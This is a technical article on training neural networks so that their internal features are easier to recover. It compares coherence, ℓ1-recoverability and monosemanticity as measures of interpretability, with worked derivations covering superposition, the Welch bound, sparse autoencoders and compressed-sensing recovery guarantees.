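# Training neural networks so that their features are easier to recover: coherence, ℓ1-recoverability and monosemanticity as measures of interpretability

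## Why features are hard to recover, and what training could change

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Most of their methods analyse a network that has already been trained. There is less work on whether training a network differently could make it easier to analyse.

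Features would be easy to recover if each neuron (one entry in a layer's list of numbers) tracked one property of the input. Some neurons do, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) observes that they seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to a single feature.

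### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents: whether a text is in French, say, or whether it mentions a dog. Suppose that there are d features, with values f = (f₁, ..., f_d), and that the layer under study has m neurons. The usual model, which Elhage and colleagues studied and which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, restate in a survey, gives each feature i a feature direction wᵢ, a vector of m numbers. The layer's output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

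h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + ... + f_d w_d = Wf

Here h is the hidden vector, and W is the m × d matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The features can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, but the hidden vector is a linear function of the feature values. A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that real networks work this way, but in a real layer the equation holds at best approximately, with a remainder that no feature accounts for.

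If d is no larger than m, the network can place every feature at right angles to all the others. Projecting h onto wᵢ then gives the value of feature i, with no contribution from the other features. But m dimensions have room for only m such directions, and a language model has many more features to represent. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including themselves, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). A neuron for each such person would almost always be inactive.

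Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of sharing, with two features and one neuron. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The directions are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A reading of +1 means that only feature 1 is active, and −1 means that only feature 2 is. At 0, the rule guesses that neither is active. This is wrong only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand at p = 0.01. The rule's R², the share of a feature's variance that it accounts for, is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99. If the network instead used the neuron for feature 1 alone and always guessed 0 for feature 2, the expected squared error would be p = 0.01. Sharing reduces the error to 2p² = 0.0002, and its error is lower than this alternative's whenever p is below one half.

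The rule is nonlinear because it handles positive and negative readings separately. It amounts to applying a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, to h and to −h. A linear readout does far worse. Half the variance of h comes from the other feature, so the best linear estimate of f₁ explains exactly half the variance of f₁, however rare the features become. A researcher who tried only linear readouts could easily conclude that the layer did not represent the feature properly, even though the nonlinear rule recovers it almost perfectly.

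### Superposition and interference

Superposition is the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions, so that some feature directions must overlap. Its price is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions. One can see where it arises by projecting h onto wᵢ:

wᵢ · h = (wᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

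The first term is the signal and the sum is cross-talk. Each term in the sum is the overlap between two directions times the value of another feature, which is zero unless that feature is active on the same input. Cross-talk therefore stays small if the overlaps are small or if few features are active at once. The sparsity level k, the largest number of features that are nonzero on one input, depends heavily on the data. The overlaps depend on the network's weights, so they are a more natural target for a change in training.

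If a layer represents three features as unit vectors in a plane, at 120° to each other, every pair has an inner product of −½. When one feature is active with value 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the negative ones, so the reading is exact. When two features are active with value 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU then keeps the right features but at half their true value, which a better decoder could correct. When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and h = 0, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features. A better decoder can therefore correct some of the errors that overlap causes, but not those where the layer has lost information.

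Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. If a network has more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature, but this can also happen when there are enough neurons. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two features lie along the axes of two neurons. If both feature directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere with each other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. The rotation changes polysemanticity, which depends on the choice of axes, but not the overlaps between feature directions. A training method that aligns features with neurons therefore has a different goal from one that reduces these overlaps, and either could succeed where the other fails.

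### Two recovery tasks

"Recovering the features" can mean two things. In the first, W is known and only the values f are missing. The vector h supplies m equations for d unknowns, so when d exceeds m there are infinitely many candidate solutions. To choose among them, we can use the fact that the true f is sparse, meaning that it has few nonzero entries. Compressed sensing, a field of applied mathematics, studies this problem of reconstructing sparse signals from too few measurements. Bricken and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. The problem is much easier when the directions overlap little, because then, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, no small group of wrong directions can approximate a right one. Conditions of this kind guarantee that the sparsest solution is unique and that solving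 a tractable substitute problem finds it.

For a real network nobody knows W. One has a large collection of hidden vectors and must estimate the directions from them, on the assumption that each vector is a sparse combination of directions. This is dictionary learning. Without the sparsity assumption it would be hopeless, because for any invertible d × d matrix Q

Wf = (WQ)(Q⁻¹f)

so the directions WQ with the values Q⁻¹f reproduce every hidden vector just as well as the true ones. Most choices of Q turn a sparse f into a dense one, and sparsity rules those out. Reordering the features, rescaling them or flipping their signs keeps f sparse, so these ambiguities remain, but they do no harm. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reaches a similar picture from the theory of classifiers: training recovers the underlying features up to an unknown linear transformation, and sparse coding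 has to undo the transformation.

Sparsity alone does not guarantee that features can be recovered. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), which proves recovery guarantees for one training algorithm, first examines whether the data determine the true features when there are more features than dimensions. If two different dictionaries explained the data equally well, no algorithm could tell which was right. Shi and colleagues therefore treat reading a feature's value and identifying its direction as separate claims, since the values can be decodable in principle even if the data do not determine the directions.

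The most common tool for attempting both tasks together is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's hidden vectors. An encoder turns each vector into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and a ReLU sets many of them to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of its own columns, weighted by the latents. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The decoder's columns estimate the feature directions, and the latents estimate the feature values. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because they resemble a language model's own layers. They worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

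They trained SAEs on 8 billion hidden vectors from a 512-neuron layer, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron was specific to Arabic script, and the one that correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Later findings have made such results harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE can do well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network across several latents. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A good score therefore does not establish that the SAE has found W.

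### Changing the network instead of the analysis

Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, search for the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two by training a model with less superposition, which is then easier to decode. Searching after training doesn't affect the model's performance and can be done on existing networks, but the analyst has to accept whatever geometry training produced. In their toy models, a penalty on hidden activations was enough to eliminate superposition, but it raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large in a language model, because superposition in effect lets a network act as if it had more neurons.

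The case for the combined approach rests on calculus. Let s be the amount of superposition and L(s) the loss. If ordinary training has minimised the loss at s*, the slope of L there is zero, so changing s by a small amount δ raises the loss by only about ½L″(s*)δ². Removing 1% of the superposition would therefore raise the loss by roughly a hundredth as much as removing 10%. So there should be some margin within which a network becomes easier to decode with almost no increase in loss. The argument is valid, but it assumes that training reached such a minimum, and it does not establish whether the margin is wide enough to make any difference to a decoder.

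In practice the proposal usually takes the form of an extra term in the training objective:

total loss = task loss + λR

The task loss measures how badly the network performs its task, R is small when the features are easy to recover, and λ sets how much task performance one is willing to give up for easier recovery. Other changes to training, such as changes to the architecture, can serve the same purpose. It remains an open question whether any such change makes f, W, or both easier to find without reducing task performance much.

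### What a surrogate has to do

Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its weights step by step to reduce a number, which requires computing how that number changes with each weight. Training a network to be easy to interpret therefore requires a surrogate, a precisely defined quantity that stands in for interpretability, and a good one is hard to find. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for a single measure of whether their SAEs were working. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally agree with their own judgement of which features made sense, so they fell back on a mixture of indicators that included looking at the features by hand.

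A surrogate should be precise enough that two people with the same network and data get the same value. It must also be computable, ideally with a gradient and quickly enough to repeat at every training step. This is harder in a language model than in a toy model, where W is a parameter that can be inspected. The feature directions in a language model are unknown, so any quantity defined on them needs an estimate or a proxy. A good value should also imply that recovery succeeds, preferably through a theorem that specifies the method and the sparsity level for which it works.

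Lastly, as the surrogate improves, people should find the network easier to understand. No theorem about h = Wf can guarantee this, since a method could recover a feature's direction perfectly and the feature might still mean nothing to a person. Much work with SAEs assumes that features will be meaningful to people. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls this the monosemanticity assumption, roughly that every variable a network represents has a meaning people can grasp in isolation, and says that it is hard to state precisely.

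Activation sparsity is the most obvious surrogate for interpretability, and it is precise and easy to compute, but optimizing it can still leave neurons hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition disappeared, but the neurons still did not have clean meanings. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes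 could not produce fully monosemantic language models, because these train on cross-entropy, the loss in this example. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one extreme form of sparsity, and it does not rule out milder aims, such as a network that is still polysemantic but easier to decode.

Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, propose another training term, which rewards a network when each unit responds to one connected region of the input space instead of scattered, unrelated inputs. Their measure is differentiable, and they tested it on an autoencoder for synthetic data and rotated handwritten digits, and on a token embedding from the language model BERT. They call the property coherence, but in compressed sensing the word means something else, and low values are desirable. Their theorem relates the shape of the set of samples to the shape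 of the set of features, but does not by itself guarantee that anyone can recover f or W from h.

Coherence (μ), in the compressed-sensing sense, is the largest absolute cosine between two different feature directions. A second candidate measure, ℓ1-recoverability, holds if every f with at most k nonzero entries is the solution of h = Wf with the smallest sum of absolute values. Both are properties of W that do not change when the layer is rotated. The third candidate, monosemanticity, holds if each neuron or latent responds to only one feature, and for neurons a 45° rotation is enough to destroy it.

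## Coherence: how much feature directions overlap

Coherence depends only on the angles between feature directions, so it is convenient to give every wᵢ length 1. This loses nothing, because halving a direction and doubling the feature's value leaves h unchanged. The cosine between two unit vectors is their inner product, and the definition becomes

μ(W) = max |wᵢ · wⱼ|, over all pairs i ≠ j

If μ = 0, all the directions are at right angles to each other, which requires d ≤ m. If μ = 1, at least two directions point the same way or opposite ways. Gaukstad and colleagues use "coherence" for an unrelated topological property.

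μ limits the error of the simplest decoder, which reads feature i by projecting h onto wᵢ. If at most k features are nonzero and their values lie between −1 and 1, the reading contains at most k cross-talk terms, each no larger than μ in magnitude, so the error is at most kμ. The error is usually smaller, because it reaches kμ only when every active feature overlaps wᵢ by the full μ and all the cross-talk terms have the same sign. Low coherence also guarantees that decoders that exploit sparsity recover f exactly if k is small enough.

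### The Welch bound

When d exceeds m, some overlap is unavoidable, and a short argument gives a lower limit on μ. Let G = WᵀW be the Gram matrix, the d × d table of inner products wᵢ · wⱼ. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its trace is d, and the trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues. But W has only m rows, so G has rank at most m, and at most m of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal to d/m, which gives m(d/m)² = d²/m. For a symmetric matrix the sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum of squared entries, so

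Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m, summed over all i and j

The diagonal contributes d to this sum, which leaves at least d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m for the d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal. The largest squared cosine is at least as large as the average one. Therefore

μ ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974. Equality requires two conditions. The eigenvalues must all be equal, so that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity (such a W is called a tight frame), and every pair of directions must have the same absolute cosine. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) surveys the arrangements that meet both conditions.

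The earlier example of three directions in the plane at 120° reaches the bound, because μ is ½ and the bound with m = 2 and d = 3 is √(1/4) = ½. In general, m + 1 directions pointing to the corners of a regular simplex reach the bound, with μ = 1/m.

For larger d, equality is uncommon. Strohmer and Heath show in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that equality in real space requires d ≤ m(m + 1)/2, but this condition does not guarantee it. For five directions in three dimensions, the bound is 1/√6, or about 0.41, but the best arrangement has μ = 1/√5, or about 0.45. The six diagonals of an icosahedron have the same μ, so a sixth direction can be included without increasing it.

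For a layer with m = 256 neurons and d = 1024 features, the bound is √(768/(256 × 1023)), or about 0.054, which corresponds to an angle of almost 87°. No set of real vectors reaches it, so the smallest possible μ is higher. According to Fickus and Mixon's survey, real vectors can reach the bound only if √(m(d − 1)/(d − m)) is an odd integer, except for simplices and the case d = 2m. Here that quantity is √341, about 18.5. In complex space, Strohmer and Heath describe sets of m² + 1 directions with μ = 1/√m, which would be 0.0625 at this width.

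The Welch bound never exceeds 1/√m, however many features the layer holds, so it is uninformative when d is very large. Shi and colleagues note that the number of directions that fit within any fixed tolerance on μ grows exponentially with m, but cross-talk accumulates when several features are active. With μ = 0.054 and k = 10 active features, kμ is 0.54, more than half a feature's full value. When d is at least 2m, μ is at least about 1/√(2m), so keeping kμ below ε takes roughly k²/(2ε²) neurons. Shi and colleagues stress that this limits what one can prove from coherence; a particular network may do much better.

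### Maximum and average overlap

The sum of squared inner products in the derivation has a name of its own. It is the frame potential,

FP(W) = Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², summed over all i and j

which Benedetto and Fickus introduced in 2003 by analogy with charges that repel each other on a sphere. Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, show that its minimum for d ≥ m is d²/m, that unit-length tight frames are exactly the arrangements that reach it, and that it has no spurious local minima. Equal angles are not necessary, and such frames exist for every d ≥ m.

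The frame potential measures average error, much as μ measures worst-case error. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance σ², and the decoder projects h onto each wᵢ, the total expected squared error is σ²(FP − d). In the layer with 256 neurons and 1024 features, this is at least 3072σ², or 3σ² per feature, three times the error from guessing zero every time. Linear readouts with separately chosen directions can reduce the total to 768σ², three quarters of the features' total variance. Good recovery in such a layer therefore needs a nonlinear decoder or features that are correlated in a helpful way.

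The maximum overlap and the average overlap can differ greatly. The table compares both for four arrangements of 1024 directions in 256 dimensions. It also gives an intermediate measure, which takes each direction's largest overlap with any other and averages these over all directions. The values for random directions are approximate.

| Arrangement | μ | Average of largest overlaps | Frame potential |
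|---|---|---|---|
| Equality in the Welch bound (impossible here) | 0.054 | 0.054 | 4096 |
| Random directions | 0.3 | 0.21 | 5120 |
| Random, but with one pair at cosine 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 5120 |
| Four copies of 256 perpendicular directions | 1 | 1 | 4096 |

In the third row, one direction has moved almost on top of another. Coherence jumps from 0.3 to 0.99, close to its worst possible value, although the other 1022 features are about as easy to read as before. The frame potential increases by about 2 out of 5120. Reporting only μ during training would suggest that the whole layer had become unreadable, but the frame potential changes too little to reveal the problem pair on its own.

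The frame potential fails more seriously in the last row, where it is at its minimum even though each direction occurs four times. When four features share a direction, h determines only the sum of their values, so no decoder can separate them. The intermediate measure detects this problem. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it to evaluate sparse autoencoders, taking a high value to mean that several latents represent the same information.

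Even the near-duplicate pair can be recovered. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction along which a network writes a feature from the probe vector that a linear decoder uses to read it. In the paper's example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a probe at right angles to "happy" still reads "cat" exactly, and vice versa. A linear readout depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and the other features' directions, so the directions themselves can be highly correlated.

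For a pair with cosine 0.99, a probe b₁ that reads the first feature and ignores the second (b₁ · w₁ = 1 and b₁ · w₂ = 0) must have length at least 1/√(1 − 0.99²), or about 7. Noise and cross-talk from the rest of the layer can then be up to seven times as large in the reading. High coherence thus means that a linear readout of the pair can be sensitive to errors, but the readout must fail only when μ = 1.

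Both measures also ignore the sign of the overlap between directions, which matters when features are never negative. In the earlier example of two features sharing one neuron, the directions were 1 and −1, so μ = 1, but a ReLU decoder recovered both features almost perfectly when they were rare. If both directions had been 1, μ and the frame potential would have been the same, but no decoder could have told which feature was active.

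### Coherence as a training target

If W is known, coherence is quick to compute. One matrix product gives every inner product and takes about d²m multiplications, or some 270 million in the layer above. But the number of multiplications grows quadratically with the number of features, and a million features would have half a trillion pairs.

The maximum has an awkward gradient, because only the worst pair receives any. Once those two directions move apart, another pair becomes the worst, and in the ideal arrangement all pairs are tied. A smoother alternative is the sum of |wᵢ · wⱼ|ᵖ over all pairs. With p = 2 this is essentially the frame potential, and as p grows the largest overlaps dominate. Mixon and colleagues derive the gradient of the frame potential, 4WWᵀW, whose column for feature i is

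4 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) wⱼ, summed over all j

A descent step changes wᵢ most along the directions it overlaps most. Training must also hold the vectors' lengths fixed, or divide by them, because otherwise shrinking the weights can reduce the penalty without changing any angle between the vectors.

Rotating the hidden space leaves all these quantities unchanged, since (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW for any rotation Q. A coherence penalty therefore does not favor features that align with neurons.

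Stretching the space is different because it can change the coherence. Take the two directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), whose cosine is about 0.98. If the network multiplies the second neuron by 10, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The next layer can divide by 10 again, so the network computes the same function. This works even with a ReLU in between, because a ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number. Coherence falls from 0.98 to zero, but a decoder that knows W can undo the stretch, so it recovers exactly what it could before. The stretch would help if the hidden vector contained noise of a fixed size, but a training run can reach low coherence this way without making exact recovery any easier.

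W is unknown for a trained language model, and recent work has mostly applied such penalties to the decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a multiple of the sum of squared entries in the lower triangle of DᵀD to the reconstruction error, where the columns of D are the SAE's estimated directions. This penalty is the frame potential of the estimated directions, up to constants. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalizes high cosines within chunks of the decoder, which avoids comparing every pair of directions.

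These penalties change the estimate of W but not the feature directions in the network. They may help the SAE find those directions when they are nearly perpendicular, but pull the estimate away from the true directions when they overlap.

### When overlap is useful

Researchers disagree about whether a network should keep its features apart. Related features often occur together, and a network may do better if they share a direction. The best evidence for this comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on vectors recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The inputs are the features, so W is known exactly, while the correlations between features come from real text.

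To see how overlap can help, consider an autoencoder without a ReLU or bias. It reconstructs feature i as |wᵢ|²fᵢ plus cross-talk, where |wᵢ| is the length of wᵢ, here allowed to differ from 1. If the features are so correlated that f varies within only m dimensions, exact reconstruction is possible, and the cross-talk then equals

(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ

It supplies the part of the signal that the feature's own direction leaves out. This arrangement also needs smaller weights, because the squared lengths of the directions add up to m, compared with about d when each feature has a direction of roughly unit length and a ReLU filters out the cross-talk. Weight decay, a common training term that penalizes large weights, therefore favors overlap between correlated features.

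Real text satisfies the condition only approximately, but Prieto and colleagues found the predicted pattern in autoencoders with a ReLU. With 200 hidden dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay. In a model with 1000 dimensions, the directions for the months lay in a circle in calendar order. No two of these directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled one another.

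A coherence penalty would work against such a circle. In these experiments, the structure disappeared as the directions approached right angles. When the hidden layer grew wide enough, the months lost their circular order, while the Roman numerals stayed ordered up to a larger width. Prieto and colleagues point to similar clusters and circles that other researchers have found in language models. They acknowledge that their own model is much simpler, and they cannot fully explain when cross-talk helps and when the network must filter it out.

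However, better reconstruction does not always mean better recovery. The autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5 in ordinary text, but close to zero when the word was the only one active. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. The autoencoder was largely inferring the word from the words that usually appear with it. This compresses the data efficiently, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the feature was present on an unusual input. For this purpose the overlap is harmful, and a penalty that removed it might be worth some increase in loss. The months support the objection more strongly, because their features overlap and are still recovered accurately.

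Coherence can also be high because the features were poorly chosen. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another. It represented each city largely by its two map coordinates. Accuracy was 98% with the full embedding, 93% with only the part that encoded the coordinates, and 22% with that part removed. If an analyst treated every city as a separate feature, neighbouring cities would have almost the same direction, and the analyst could conclude that the network separated its features badly. If the two coordinates were the features instead, their directions need not overlap. A coherence score therefore depends on the list of features used to compute it, and a coherence penalty based on the wrong list could damage a representation that was already simple.

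One response to this objection is to make the penalty more selective. Garg and colleagues' distinction between directions and probes suggests penalizing the overlap between each feature's probe and the other features' directions, so that related features may stay close as long as a linear decoder can tell them apart. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) similarly pushes the encoder vector of one feature to be perpendicular to the decoder vector of another, but it applies this penalty only to broad, top-level features, so the more specific ones beneath them can overlap. This answers the objection only if related features, such as those for months and seasonal words, fall under the same broad feature, and real text contains many associations between features that don't.

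Other work keeps a single level of features but changes which overlaps are penalized. *MetaSAEs* (2026) criticizes OrtSAE for treating all pairs alike, and instead penalizes a direction if a second SAE can rebuild it from a few components. To protect rare features, *C²R* (2026) uses a penalty that depends on how strongly the latents activate and is weighted by their cosine similarity. Adding this penalty to OrtSAE improved on OrtSAE alone, so the results do not show that uniform separation is harmful. All of these experiments changed the SAE rather than the underlying network, so they do not establish how much useful structure a language model would lose if it were trained to keep related features apart.

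## Sparse recoverability by ℓ1 minimisation

Low coherence limits the error of a decoder that reads one feature at a time. A decoder can do better by looking for a single sparse vector f that explains the whole hidden vector. This suggests measuring recoverability more directly, by how many features can be active at once before such a decoder fails.

### From counting nonzeros to the ℓ1 norm

If an analyst knows W, the most direct way to decode h is to choose, among all f with Wf = h, the one with the fewest nonzero entries, but this is the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier. The number of nonzeros stays the same when a nonzero value grows or shrinks, so it gives an algorithm little guidance. The analyst could instead test every possible set of active features, but with nine active features out of 1024 there are about 3 × 10²¹ sets.

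The usual remedy, called basis pursuit or ℓ1 minimisation, replaces the count with the ℓ1 norm ‖f‖₁, the sum of the absolute values:

minimise ‖f‖₁ subject to Wf = h

If we write each fᵢ as the difference of two non-negative numbers, this becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

A small example shows why ℓ1 minimisation tends to give a sparse answer. Take three directions in the plane, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.71, 0.71), and let only feature 3 be active, with value 1. The solutions of Wf = h are the vectors (0.71(1 − t), 0.71(1 − t), t) for any number t. The ℓ1 norm is 1.41 − 0.41t between t = 0 and t = 1 and grows as t moves outside that range, so the minimum is at t = 1, which gives the true f. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives (0.35, 0.35, 0.5), with all three features active. This is because spreading the same total of absolute values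 over more features lowers the sum of squares but leaves the ℓ1 norm unchanged.

### The null space property

A layer is ℓ1-recoverable at level k if every f with at most k nonzero entries is the unique solution of the ℓ1 problem for h = Wf. Whether this holds depends only on the kernel of W, the set of vectors v with Wv = 0. These are the changes to the feature values that leave the hidden vector as it was. For a set S of features, let v_S be v with all entries outside S set to zero, and let v_R be the remainder, so that v = v_S + v_R. The null space property of order k is the condition

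‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_R‖₁ for every nonzero v in the kernel and every set S of k features

This is equivalent to ℓ1-recoverability at level k. Suppose that the property holds, that f is nonzero only on S, and that g is a different vector with Wg = Wf. Then v = g − f is a nonzero vector in the kernel. Outside S, g equals v. Inside S, the triangle inequality gives ‖f + v_S‖₁ ≥ ‖f‖₁ − ‖v_S‖₁. Therefore

‖g‖₁ ≥ ‖f‖₁ − ‖v_S‖₁ + ‖v_R‖₁ > ‖f‖₁

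and f is the unique minimiser. For the converse, suppose that the layer is ℓ1-recoverable at level k, and take any nonzero v in the kernel and any set S of k features. Since Wv = 0, the vectors v_S and −v_R produce the same hidden vector. They are different, because v is nonzero. As v_S has at most k nonzero entries, it must be the unique minimiser, so ‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_R‖₁.

Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, express the same condition through a constant αₖ, the largest share of ‖v‖₁ that k entries of a nonzero kernel vector v can contribute. The layer is ℓ1-recoverable at level k exactly when αₖ < ½. For three directions at 120° in the plane, the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). One entry contributes a third of the norm and two entries contribute two thirds, so the layer is recoverable at k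 = 1 but not at k = 2.

Like μ, ℓ1-recoverability is a worst-case measure, because a few linearly dependent directions can make it fail for the whole layer. If r directions are linearly dependent, some kernel vector has at most r nonzero entries. The larger half of those entries holds at least half of the vector's norm, so recoverability fails once k reaches r/2. For example, if the directions for three months lay in a plane, the layer would not be recoverable at k = 2, however well it separated its other features.

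ℓ1-recoverability avoids one weakness of μ. Multiplying W by any invertible matrix leaves the kernel unchanged, so stretching the hidden space cannot improve a network's ℓ1-recoverability, although it can improve its coherence. ℓ1-recoverability does depend on the units of the features. If w₁ in the 120° example becomes half as long, the kernel consists of the multiples of (2, 1, 1), the first entry accounts for half of the ℓ1 norm, and recoverability fails even at k = 1. A training term based on this measure would have to fix the units, for example by scaling all features to the same typical size.

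### What coherence guarantees

Low coherence implies ℓ1-recoverability. If all directions have length 1, the layer is recoverable at every level

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

To prove this, take v in the kernel. Since Wv = 0, the inner product of wᵢ with Wv is also zero, which gives

vᵢ = −Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) vⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

Each overlap is at most μ in magnitude, so |vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), and rearranging gives |vᵢ| ≤ ‖v‖₁ μ/(1 + μ). The magnitudes of any k entries therefore sum to at most a fraction kμ/(1 + μ) of ‖v‖₁, which is less than ½ exactly when k is below the stated limit.

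The guarantee cannot be improved for m + 1 directions pointing to the corners of a regular simplex. Their coherence is μ = 1/m, so the guarantee covers k < (m + 1)/2. The kernel consists of the multiples of (1, ..., 1), so any k entries of a nonzero kernel vector account for less than half of its ℓ1 norm exactly when k < (m + 1)/2.

The guarantee is weak when there are many more features than neurons. For m = 256 and d = 1024, even a layer at the Welch bound would have μ ≈ 0.054, and ½(1 + 1/0.054) is about 9.7, so the guarantee covers at most 9 active features. Random directions have μ ≈ 0.3, which covers only 2. Whenever d is at least 2m, the guarantee covers fewer than ½(1 + √(2m)) active features, so this number grows at most in proportion to √m, as it does under the cross-talk bound kμ.

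The guarantee can also drop without recovery getting worse. Garg and colleagues build highly correlated directions by adding a shared component to each of them. A simple version adds one neuron with weight 3 for every feature, which raises all cosines to about 0.9 and lowers the guarantee to k = 1. But the new neuron also adds an equation that kernel vectors must satisfy (their entries must sum to zero), so the kernel cannot grow, and the features are at least as recoverable as before.

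### Beyond the square root

The restricted isometry property looks at whole groups of directions instead of pairs. It holds at order k with constant δₖ if

(1 − δₖ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖x‖² for every x with at most k nonzero entries

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. In other words, any k feature directions are nearly orthonormal. The difference of two k-sparse vectors has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if δ₂ₖ < 1, two different k-sparse inputs cannot produce the same h. Recovery by ℓ1 minimisation needs slightly more. Tillmann and Pfetsch cite δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, about 0.41, as one sufficient condition, and δₖ < 0.307 as another.

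The coherence bound δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ covers the worst case, in which all overlaps in a group add up. With random directions the overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel, so the constant for a typical group grows only like √(k/m). The condition must hold for every group at once, which adds a logarithmic factor. Suitable random directions therefore allow exact recovery of every k-sparse f with m of the order of k log(d/k), so k can be nearly proportional to m.

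This statement describes growth, so it can be unhelpful at a particular size. For random directions with m = 256, the condition δ₂ₖ < 0.41 fails for typical groups before k reaches 10. Restricted isometry is sufficient but not necessary for recovery, so ℓ1 minimisation may still succeed when the condition fails.

Asking whether ℓ1 minimisation recovers most sparse inputs, instead of all of them, gives a sharper picture. The vectors with ‖f‖₁ ≤ 1 form a cross-polytope, the d-dimensional version of an octahedron, and sparse vectors lie on its low-dimensional faces. W projects this polytope into m dimensions. *Living on the edge* (2013) summarises David Donoho's argument that ℓ1 minimisation recovers f if and only if the face containing f projects to a face of the projected polytope. Otherwise, some other vector gives the same h with an equal or smaller ℓ1 norm. Counting the surviving faces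 gives the fraction of active sets and sign patterns that ℓ1 minimisation recovers.

Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, state the resulting theorem for W with independent Gaussian entries. As the layer grows with m/d and k/m held fixed, the recovered fraction tends to 1 if k/m is below a threshold and to 0 if it is above. With s = k/d and φ the standard normal density, the threshold is the solution of

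m/d = min over τ ≥ 0 of [ s(1 + τ²) + 2(1 − s) ∫ (u − τ)² φ(u) du ], with the integral from τ to infinity

At m/d = ¼ this gives k/m ≈ 0.27, or about 68 active features for m = 256. The coherence guarantee covers at most 9 active features in the best possible layer of this size, and 2 in a random one. When m/d is small, *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* gives the approximation k/m ≈ 1/(2 log(d/m)). For a layer with 4096 neurons and a thousand times as many features, this approximation gives nearly 300 active features, while the coherence guarantee gives about 32.

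These figures apply to typical inputs, but ℓ1-recoverability at level k requires success on every k-sparse input. The threshold for that must be lower, and Donoho treated it separately. The transition is also gradual in a layer of finite size, so recovery near the threshold is unreliable.
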